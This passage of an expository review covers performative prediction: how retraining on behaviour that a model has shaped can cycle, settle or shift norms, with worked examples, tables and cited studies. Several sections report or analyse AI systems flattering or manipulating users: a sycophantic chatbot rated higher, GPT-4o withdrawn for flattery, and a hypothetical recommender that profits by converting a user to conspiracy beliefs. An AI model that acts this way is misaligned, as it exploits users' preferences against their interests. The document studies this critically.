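Stable points often exist when ρ is above 1, but they can be extremely hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that when ρ is just above 1, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which researchers doubt can be done efficiently. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and people respond linearly. In the worst case, any method that works by refitting models needs exponentially many refits. A better optimiser may therefore not help when retraining keeps cycling.

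Farina and Perdomo get around this by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The developer keeps all the versions released so far and picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture leads to. They prove that a developer can always reach a stable mixture, however people respond, by using a *no-regret* learning rule. Over many rounds, such a rule does almost as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight. This holds even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model, so it also holds when people merely react to the model. Averaging over the rounds is the same as averaging over the mixture, so the guarantee applies to the mixture too.

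Gradient descent, the standard method of training models in small steps, is a no-regret rule for many losses, and so is retraining on all past data instead of only the latest. Retraining on all past data gives the jam forecasts 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, which approach the best forecast of 1/2. The developer no longer has a reason to change anything, but the road still jams every other day. The theorem is about how well predictions fit, so it doesn't rule out traffic that never calms down.

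Each round also requires releasing a model and watching how people respond. A social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. In a later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo cut the number of releases to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision, and prove that this can hardly be improved at high precision. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a model with ten parameters needs about 70 releases to come within 0.001 of stability, compared with about a million under the general guarantee for gradient descent. The saving disappears for very large models because only the new count grows with the number of parameters.

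The same paper connects mixtures with the original theory by showing that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a suitable mixture gives a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

### A stable signal

These guarantees say little about where retraining ends up. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gets a much more specific answer by assuming more about people's response. He takes a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the quality of the video and partly on the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If f is the current prediction, the average watch time is

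a f* + b f

The *stable signal* f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, a is its strength, and b is the strength of the feedback. The developer fits each new version by squared error plus a penalty, d times the squared prediction, that discourages large predictions. Adding a penalty of this sort is called *regularisation*. The result is a simple update:

f(t+1) = (a f* + b f(t)) / (1 + d)

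Setting f(t+1) equal to f(t) gives the fixed point, a f*/(1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the prediction's distance from this point by b/(1 + d), so for positive feedback, retraining converges when b is below 1 + d. Suppose a f* is 5 minutes for some video and the first prediction is 0.

| Feedback b | Penalty d | Next three predictions (minutes) | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 | 10 |
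| 0.8 | 0 | 5, 9, 12.2 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5, 11, 18.2 | never; grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3, 6, 8.1 | 16.7 |

With b = 1.2 and no penalty, the formula still gives a stable point, at −25 minutes, but retraining moves away from it, and it would be useless anyway. At b = 1 there is no stable point, because no number equals itself plus five.

Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data. Here it damps the feedback, so any d above 0.2 makes the process with b = 1.2 converge, but to an inaccurate prediction. With d = 0.5 the model settles on a prediction of 16.7 minutes, but people shown that video then watch for 5 + 1.2 × 16.7 = 25 minutes. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that adding regularisation to force convergence may remove the equilibria worth finding.

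Two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, so the ratio of the second change to the first, which equals b/(1 + d), is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 5 from 7.5 leaves the stable part, 5 minutes, and the developer can then calculate the end point of 10 minutes without further retraining. An evaluator with access to three successive versions could do the same. The method fails if the signal or the feedback changed between releases, because those changes also affect the ratio.

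Hardt sums up the result with the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality. He argues that retraining eventually settles on quality. With feedback that strong and no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds. In general, retraining preserves the ranking of items by the signal, but not the absolute numbers. If only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale the predictions to a fixed size after each round, which makes retraining converge to the right ranking however strong the positive feedback is.

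The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt's formulas also cover feedback that varies between items, and in that case the order can flip. Suppose one video has a signal of 5 minutes and a feedback strength of b = 0.5, while a worse one has a signal of 3 minutes and b = 0.8, perhaps because people watch it only when it is shown to them. Without regularisation, the better video settles at 10 minutes and the worse one at 15. A regularisation penalty above 0.25 restores the right order, but a platform would need to know both feedback strengths to know that it needed one.

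### When there is no signal to find

The theory applies only if part of the outcome is independent of the model and that part stays the same over many rounds, or at least settles down. The model's influence must add to that part in proportion to the prediction, either directly or after a standard transformation such as the log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes. Every kind of case must also keep appearing in the data.

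Video quality may well be independent of the model, but a convention hardly is. People use a slang word or a standard greeting because others use it, and if they learn from the model what others use, little remains that is independent of the model. With a f* = 0, the update becomes f(t+1) = b f(t)/(1 + d). When b is 1 and there is no penalty, the first version's predictions never change. When the developer rescales after each round, the first version's ranking persists under any positive feedback. In both cases the outcome depends on which model came first, and retraining does not reveal that a different first model would have led to a different outcome. Beliefs that people take from a chatbot and later repeat to it can become locked in the same way.

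Language models are an intermediate case. Hardt treats newly written human text as the stable signal and the output of earlier models as the feedback. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% is fresh human text, each round again removes a tenth of the error. But developers rarely throw old data away. If they keep it all and add new text in the same proportions, the error falls much more slowly, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it leaves out the sampling errors that can make a model degenerate after repeated training on generated text. It also assumes that people go on writing as they would have without the models, which is doubtful for writers who accept a program's suggested phrases.

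### People who respond gradually

So far we have assumed that people respond immediately to each version of the model and are unaffected by earlier ones. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. For instance, a loan applicant starts with a credit history shaped by their response to an earlier version of the bank's model.

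This memory makes it harder for retraining to settle. In an example from the paper, each round's outcome is 1, plus e times the last outcome, plus e times the current prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2e times the last. With e = 0.4, the outcome settles at 5. With e = 0.6, it grows without limit, although without memory it would have settled at 2.5. The general condition for settling tightens from eβ/γ < 1 to e(1 + β/γ) < 1.

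Waiting until people have finished responding before retraining does not help in the example when e = 0.6. If the developer holds the prediction fixed, outcomes settle after moving 1.5 times as far as the prediction did, so the next version's prediction changes more than it would have without the wait. With e = 0.4, waiting does reduce the number of retrainings. Brown and colleagues found the same reduction in most of their simulations of loan applicants, although waiting took more time overall.

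In those simulations, one group of applicants reacted to the current model, a second to the previous one and a third to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group got about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and about 2.1% more when it waited. The difference vanished once the model had converged, so comparing only the end states would have missed it. Except when applicants responded most strongly, accuracy levelled off well before the model stopped changing, so a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence that people and the model have settled.

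For an evaluator, the most useful idea in the paper is *long-run loss*, which is a model's loss after people have fully adapted to it, assuming the developer keeps it in place. The optimum is then the model with the lowest long-run loss. The definition works only if people eventually settle on one response to a fixed model, and the paper acknowledges there is no clear way to verify this in practice.

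Ordinary distribution shift continues during retraining. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies it together with the shift that the model causes. The stable point and the optimum then move over time, and the paper shows when repeated retraining can track them. In Hardt's model, the effect of the starting point still fades if the feedback stays safely below 1 + d, but under arbitrary changes retraining may not converge to a single point.

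### Learning from only some of the people

A pilot can mislead even when it provides complete data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a company that tries out a routing model on users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the pilot users behave in ways that confirm the predictions, but the wider population behaves in ways that make them wrong. Retraining on the pilot then strengthens the patterns that will fail. The paper proves limits on how large the error can be, which depend on the number of people in the pilot and on how many of them changed their behaviour. The more a model changes a population, the less its developer can safely conclude about it. In the paper's case study of German job seekers, where predicted risk of long-term unemployment decides who gets training, the guarantee weakens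 as the predictions send more people to training.

A lender has a harder problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can ruin retraining even if nobody responds to the model. In its example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1, and the rest have x = +1. The model gives each applicant a score of θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. With complete data the best choice would be θ = 0, which accepts everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only applicants with x = +1. Since they all repay, retraining on their data treats x = +1 as a predictor of repayment and raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model then gives the applicants with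 x = −1 a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would.

Further retraining doesn't change the model, because it already fits all the data the lender can collect while using it. Both this model and θ = 0 pass the usual check for a stable point, and the lender's choice of first version is the only thing that determines which one it ends up with. A developer who finds that retraining no longer changes the model should therefore ask whose outcomes are missing before calling it an equilibrium.

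As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues assume a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train against a pessimistic estimate of the loss within that range. When ordinary retraining on complete data would converge, their method stays within a bounded distance of the same stable point. In a lending simulation with 100,000 observations per round, their method was closer to that point after 400 rounds than any of the alternatives, including training on accepted applicants alone. Reusing data from earlier releases hardly helped on its own.

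To narrow the ranges, the lender has to know how much the chance of repaying can differ between similar applicants. It cannot learn this from records of accepted applicants if it accepts them by a strict cutoff. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small number of applicants whom the simulated lender accepted at random. A real lender could do the same, but it would have to make some loans that its model predicts will fail.

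## How retraining on adapted behaviour can shift norms

A lender's model predicts what people will do, while many newer systems imitate people. Chatbots learn to write from human writing, and driving software can learn from recordings of human drivers. People respond to how such a system behaves, their responses enter the training data as ordinary human behaviour, and the next version imitates those responses.

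Each round of adaptation and retraining can shift a *norm*, a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect them to do the same. *Norm drift* is a gradual change in a norm over repeated rounds.

### A car that copies how people yield

Suppose that human drivers in some city yield to other cars 80% of the time. A company trains self-driving cars on recordings of these drivers, so its cars also yield 80% of the time. The engineers compare the cars with current human driving, find a perfect match and release them.

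Drivers who share the road with many such cars adjust to them. In this example, people come to yield with frequency

h = 0.2 + 0.6a

where a is how often the AI cars yield. People would still yield 20% of the time if the cars never did, and 80% of the time if the cars always did. With a = 0.8, they yield 68% of the time. If the company never changes the cars, people stay at 68%. If it retrains the cars on new recordings of human drivers, the cars copy the 68%, people respond by yielding 61% of the time, and so on down to 50%.

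| Version | AI cars yield | People then yield | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 2 | 68% | 60.8% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 60.8% | 56.5% | 4.3 points |
| Settled state | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Each version matches human driving perfectly on the day of its release, and the gap that opens afterwards is smaller every time. Drivers become less considerate, but an engineer who looked only at accuracy would see a product that keeps improving.

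With other coefficients, the norm would improve. If people yield with frequency c + ka and k is between 0 and 1, retraining settles at c/(1 − k). When k = 0.6, this is above 80% if c is above 0.32. With c = 0.36, people would yield 84% of the time after the first release, then 86%, then 88%, and eventually 90%.

The company can learn the direction of the drift from its first version, by checking whether people who meet cars that yield 80% of the time yield more or less than 80% of the time themselves. The size of the drift is harder to estimate, because the total change is the first change divided by 1 − k. In the original example, a first drop of 12 points grows to 30. With k = 0.9 and c = 0.06, the first version would lower yielding by only two points, which could easily be missed in a trial, but retraining would eventually lower it by 20.

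The company could choose a driving style directly, as Waymo has done, instead of copying people. If its cars yielded every time, they would fail a test that compares them with how people drive now, but people would go on yielding 80% of the time.

Some models always reproduce the most common behaviour instead of matching how often it occurs. A car with such a model would yield every time, because most drivers do, and people would keep yielding 80% of the time. But if yielding had ever dropped below 50%, the cars would never yield, and people would end up yielding 20% of the time. Copying the majority therefore creates two induced equilibria, and the starting point determines which one people reach.

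The example assumes that people yield less to a machine than to a person who behaves the same way. Experiments with money games give this some support. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in all five games made decisions that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI instead of a person. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a more mixed result. People who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. Drivers might take advantage of a car that always yields. If so, the straight-line formula would be too optimistic about such cars.

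### Why filtering out AI output does not stop the drift

Norm drift is easy to confuse with *model collapse*, in which generative models get worse because they train on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a simple case in *Position*. A program fits a bell curve to real data, draws new points from the curve, discards the old data, and fits the next curve to the new points. Each sample is finite, so each fit is slightly off, and the errors accumulate. Over many rounds the curve narrows towards a single point, and its centre moves away from the true centre.

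Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that many of the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all earlier data, but they take seriously the risk that models lose rare cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and that accumulating real data in each generation mitigates it.

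In the yielding example, the company trains only on records of human drivers, with no synthetic data. Even if its engineers removed the AI cars from the recordings, the rate at which people yield would still fall from 68% to 61% to 56%, because the cars have already changed how people drive. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe this as a loop "one step upstream, in people". They argue that the usual remedies for model collapse (filtering out synthetic text, keeping text from before AI, or paying people to write new text) can keep a collection of text clean but cannot make the people who write it independent of AI again.

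Their argument is strongest against filtering and newly commissioned text. Old data partly help in the yielding example. If half of every training set came from before the cars arrived, people would settle at 63% and the cars at 71%. If the company used only old records, it would be back to the frozen model, with people at 68%. A chatbot trained only on old data would also miss later changes in language and custom that were unrelated to AI.

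Recording only people who don't use AI might not help either. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) suggests that habits formed with a chatbot can spread to non-users through conversation. In the paper's example, AI makes one family member certain about political claims, and checking less becomes normal for the whole household. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

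### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Some of the best evidence that people take on a model's habits comes from speech. Early versions of ChatGPT often used certain words, such as "delve". The spread of these words in writing may only mean that ChatGPT wrote some of the text. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, enlarged in 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied unscripted conversation in about 825,000 podcast episodes.

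To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the frequencies of words that ChatGPT does not favour and that had followed the same trend as "delve" before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, had already found such words increasing in talks at machine-learning conferences, but conference speakers often work from a script.

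An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that a chatbot's word choices can influence the words people use later. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment didn't test how long the effect lasts.

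The podcasts suggest the shift doesn't always last. From mid-2024 the use of "delve" fell, and in science and technology podcasts it ended up 15% below the estimate. By then the press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues think the word fell partly because speakers avoided it and partly because the models had changed. If avoidance matters, a norm can shift back once people notice where it came from. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associated them with AI.

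The result matters for norms because people picked up words such as "delve" without noticing and without being paid to. The choice of word has little effect in itself, but Yakura and colleagues ask whether people might pick up more consequential ways of thinking in the same way. They also conclude that human speech, which researchers had expected to limit model collapse by giving later models an independent source, now contains some of the models' own patterns.

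### People who know that they are training an AI

People may also adjust to a model that does not exist yet. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool studied this with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they find unfair, though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

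In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 participants accepted or rejected 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers told about half of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did, but treated fair offers the same way. In a second experiment, people did the same when only strangers would meet the AI. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

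*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour when they returned to the task, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. An AI trained on the first session would therefore have learned from behaviour that was unusual at the time but was becoming usual.

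Later work by the same group suggests that people don't plan this very carefully. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a follow-up session. Participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept such offers from them later. A forecast that assumed everyone maximises their own earnings would have got this wrong.

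Here the loop seems to push towards what the participants saw as fairness. The same willingness to teach can also make a system less fair. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users were deliberately training it to be racist.

### One model that learns from everyone

A chatbot that learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back may persuade a whole population of something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this *lock-in* when the belief becomes dominant and new evidence can hardly change it.

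Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone takes a new, noisy measurement each round. Users also hear the chatbot's latest estimate, and the chatbot hears theirs, but users do not talk to one another. Each of them averages what they measured with what they heard, giving more weight to more confident sources. The chatbot multiplies each user's stated confidence by a trust factor λ1, and each user multiplies the chatbot's by λ2. If u is a user's confidence, m is the chatbot's, and p is the confidence that comes from one's own measurements, then

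u(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ2 m(t)

m(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N − 1) λ1 u(t)

Adding up confidence like this is correct only if the sources are independent. The chatbot's estimate is not independent because it already includes what the user told it earlier, so the user counts the same evidence twice. After two rounds, the users' old confidence comes back to them multiplied by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone approaches the true number. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence per round. The group then becomes certain of whatever its early measurements suggested and has zero probability of ever reaching the true number. All 15 simulations with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value. At exactly 1, the group still moves towards the true number but becomes overconfident.

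With 100 users, the product of the number of users and the two trust factors exceeds 1 if both factors exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but add that people trust each source less as a group grows. For example, a talk with five friends may sway someone more than a poll of five million people.

The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the final belief is. If users make independent errors, an average over many of them may be quite accurate before the chatbot's echo of their beliefs dominates, and the group would end up overconfident but nearly right. Lock-in would do more damage if users shared an error from the start or if the truth changed later, but the model includes neither case. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users.

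Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave the agents opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have left the US Supreme Court earlier. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the agents then revised their views. On all four topics, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale.

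The agents' agreement is unsurprising, since they were instructed to consult an authority they believed to be an expert and saw no outside evidence. Their agreement on extreme views is more interesting. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions about Ginsburg averaged near 0.5 at the start and ended around 0.9, whereas simple averaging would have kept them near the middle. The language model's own bias may have caused the shift, so another model might produce a different result.

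The same paper also looks at real use through WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through one website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts tend to be in the tree, and focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

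Over the year, diversity on moral and political subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all subjects, it fell for both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, but they doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. Diversity may also have risen because users were learning how many things a chatbot can do.

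The timing also supports the hypothesis. There were enough data to examine three dates when the website switched to a newer GPT version, and on the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three. Most other influences, such as a slow change in who uses chatbots, would alter the trend gradually, so a sudden turn suggests that the switch contributed. Among the most active 1% of users, each version change was also associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two.

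This timing can link the drop to the new version, but not to the data that version was trained on. A new version may write in a different style, refuse different requests or handle different tasks, and any of these could change what people type, even if the developer had trained it only on old books. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why the drops occur, and call the results early-stage evidence.

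### Separate models for separate audiences

Developers also train chatbots on users' ratings, and people don't always rate highest the advice that is best for everyone involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared advice about personal conflicts from a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to flatter and agree with the user, with advice from one that does not. The sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to repair the conflict, possibly in part because it mentioned the other person less often. Yet participants trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. Training on such ratings would reinforce behaviour that makes people less willing to repair conflicts. By OpenAI's account, user ratings helped to make a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it in 2025.

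If different groups rate different chatbots, their ratings could also make the chatbots diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

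To test how such audiences would change a model, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. Nine in ten of the simulated users were Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. The copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the differences on average matched the politics of the feedback.

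Törnberg and colleagues chose an extreme mix of users to make any effect visible. With gentler training, the copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since the researchers never trained two copies on the same mix for comparison. But the political direction was the same every time, which chance would not explain.

They then simulated the process with 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models, partly by political fit. Each model moved towards the average opinion of its current users, while regularisation pulled it back towards neutral. In the standard version, a model that kept the same audience would settle five-sixths of the way from neutral to that audience's average opinion. Small initial differences between models attracted different users, whose feedback made the differences larger. When the researchers reassigned the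 feedback to random models, the differences barely grew. Whether they grow in reality depends on how strongly users perceive political differences between models. In the simulation, the differences grew under some plausible values for this perception but not under others.

The simulated users switch chatbots but never change their opinions. The simulation therefore shows how models and their audiences might separate, but does not cover what people would come to believe afterwards. Törnberg and colleagues also did not test whether real users would notice the differences that the training produced and switch because of them.

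Pooling everyone's feedback is the obvious remedy, and in a single run with a smaller model it cut disagreement between the copies from 32% to 4%. But in Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in arises when a chatbot learns from everyone and answers everyone. A developer who pools feedback to keep political groups from drifting apart may therefore make it easier for all of them to share a mistake. Törnberg and colleagues also point out that somebody has to decide whose preferences count in the pool, and by how much.

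### How much of the loop anyone has observed

Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closest to reproducing the whole loop in the laboratory, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people called 53% of them more sad. A neural network trained on these answers labelled 65% as more sad. New participants then judged faces alongside the network. They began without a bias, calling 50% of the sets more sad, but by the last round they called 61% more sad before seeing the network's answer to each one.

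The network exaggerated the bias in people's answers because those answers were noisy. When it could tell little from a face, it could still be right more often by favouring the more common answer. When trained on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. A car that copies the majority would likewise always yield. When the training answers were accurate apart from a 3% bias, the network's bias was also 3%. People who used an accurate AI got better at the task, so the loop can also spread good judgement.

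Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the judgements of the people who had shifted to 61%, so nobody knows whether the bias would have grown further, levelled off or faded as participants gained practice. Without an AI, people's bias shrank after the first few minutes.

Outside the laboratory, the word "delve" comes close to being an example of people adapting to a model and then changing later models. A model's habit entered human speech, and later models behaved differently. But OpenAI's later models moved away from the word while people were still using it more than before, so they were not simply copying the new way of speaking. The WildChat dataset covers real users through several model updates, but it can't establish that changes in users caused the models to change. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno described as unstudied the closed loop in which AI makes people's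 output more uniform and that output is used to train the next AI.

AI companies disclose little about how users' behaviour enters the next model, so an outsider who sees a norm change after an update cannot trace the cause. A company could test directly whether training on adapted behaviour shifts norms. It would train one new version on records of people who had used the previous version and another on records of similar people who had not, then give each version to randomly chosen users. Any difference in how the two groups of users later behaved would come from the adapted data. Qiu and colleagues also suggest an experiment for researchers without access to a company's models, in which a browser extension changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers.

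## What makes one settled state worse than another

An experiment could show that retraining on adapted behaviour shifts a norm, but not that the new norm is worse. Suppose drivers in a city with cars that copy human driving used to yield 80% of the time and have settled at 50%. If they have come to like the brisker style, they may rate the roads as highly as before. Anyone who calculates equilibrium selection risk must therefore first decide what counts as welfare.

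An evaluator could judge a settled state by what people wanted before the release, what they want after it, or what they would choose for everyone together. The evaluator could instead measure something that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, such as injuries, skill or income. Each standard works well in some cases and leads to strange conclusions in others.

### Preferences before and after release

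Engineers face the same choice when they train an assistant to satisfy a user whose wishes it can change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write a person's satisfaction with one step as R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the AI's action, and s′ is the situation that follows. θ now stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. The same action can therefore get two different scores, depending on which θ we use.

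In the paper's main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer after one round. At first Bob scores each such round at −100, but once he believes the theories he scores it at +100. Ten rounds therefore total −1,000 by his initial preferences and +1,000 by his later ones. If each round is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is +800, because he dislikes only the first. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time maximise roughly this last total. Such a system gains by converting Bob whenever it plans at least three rounds ahead.

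The best argument for using Bob's original preferences is that the system did not influence them. But original preferences can be bad for the person who holds them. Charlie, another of the paper's users, starts talking to a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot judged by his initial preferences should encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. And if Bob had been a believer from the start, the system would have to restore his belief whenever he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It comes from the scoring rule, unlike the lock-in of beliefs among a chatbot's users. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because he would ask to stay as he is.

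Judging by later preferences works better for Charlie if the therapy succeeds, since he can look back and approve of the change. It fails for Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, so the assistant would get an excellent score in a satisfaction survey after its release.

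We can't tell from the numbers alone whether to believe the earlier or the later Bob. They would be the same if the system were teaching him to enjoy opera, and many people would then side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for combining a person's changing preferences, including one based on what the person would have come to want without the AI. They find that every rule either rewards influence that people may object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would judge the result at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, the only option this rule allows is to do nothing.

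This strict rule may be more useful to an evaluator than to a designer. A designer has to choose what the system does, but an evaluator can just report that the earlier and later Bob disagree. If they agree, nobody has to choose between them. To find out whether they agree, the evaluator must ask people before the release, because afterwards only the changed people are left to ask.

Later work has mostly questioned whether AI should serve the preferences people have at one moment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes two examples. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argued in 2025 that preferences only stand in for values, norms and reasons, and cannot themselves be the target. Kanwal and Tran (2026) want to govern how AI influences the development of preferences over the long run. Earlier, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed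 weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Someone would still have to choose the weights, or decide which developments in preferences are good.

### What people would choose for everyone

Bob and Alice each use a system alone, but people whose choices affect one another can all choose to use a product and still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

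Economists usually value a free service by how much a user would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. The researchers measured this first. They offered each student a series of sums for deactivating their account for four weeks. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a selected student would receive it only if they had already agreed to leave for less, so students gained nothing by exaggerating their price. Next, the students named their price for leaving if all other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave for pay. Finally, they said how much money they would demand, or give up, to have all participating students deactivate their accounts, themselves included.

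| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | must be paid $55 | must be paid $47 |
| User leaves after others have been asked to leave for pay | must be paid $39 | must be paid $37 |
| Everyone leaves, valued by users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, valued by non-users | would pay $65 | would pay $39 |

These are averages over 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. The usual measure makes both platforms look valuable because it compares using them with being left out. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that among people who kept using a platform they wished did not exist, fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps. Users valued those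 highly even when everyone would have lost them together, so the negative values for social media don't seem to be an artefact of the method.

Even after others had been asked to leave, users still wanted to be paid $39 or $37 to leave too. This makes the trap different from Leibo's game of three conventions, in which two players who moved to the better convention together would stay there. Many of these students would have a reason to come back, so a campus might stay off TikTok only under a ban or with continuing payments. However, the rest of the world would still have been on the platforms, which may explain part of the payment users still wanted.

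The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram version had put the chance of this at 45% on average. The sample is also selective, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

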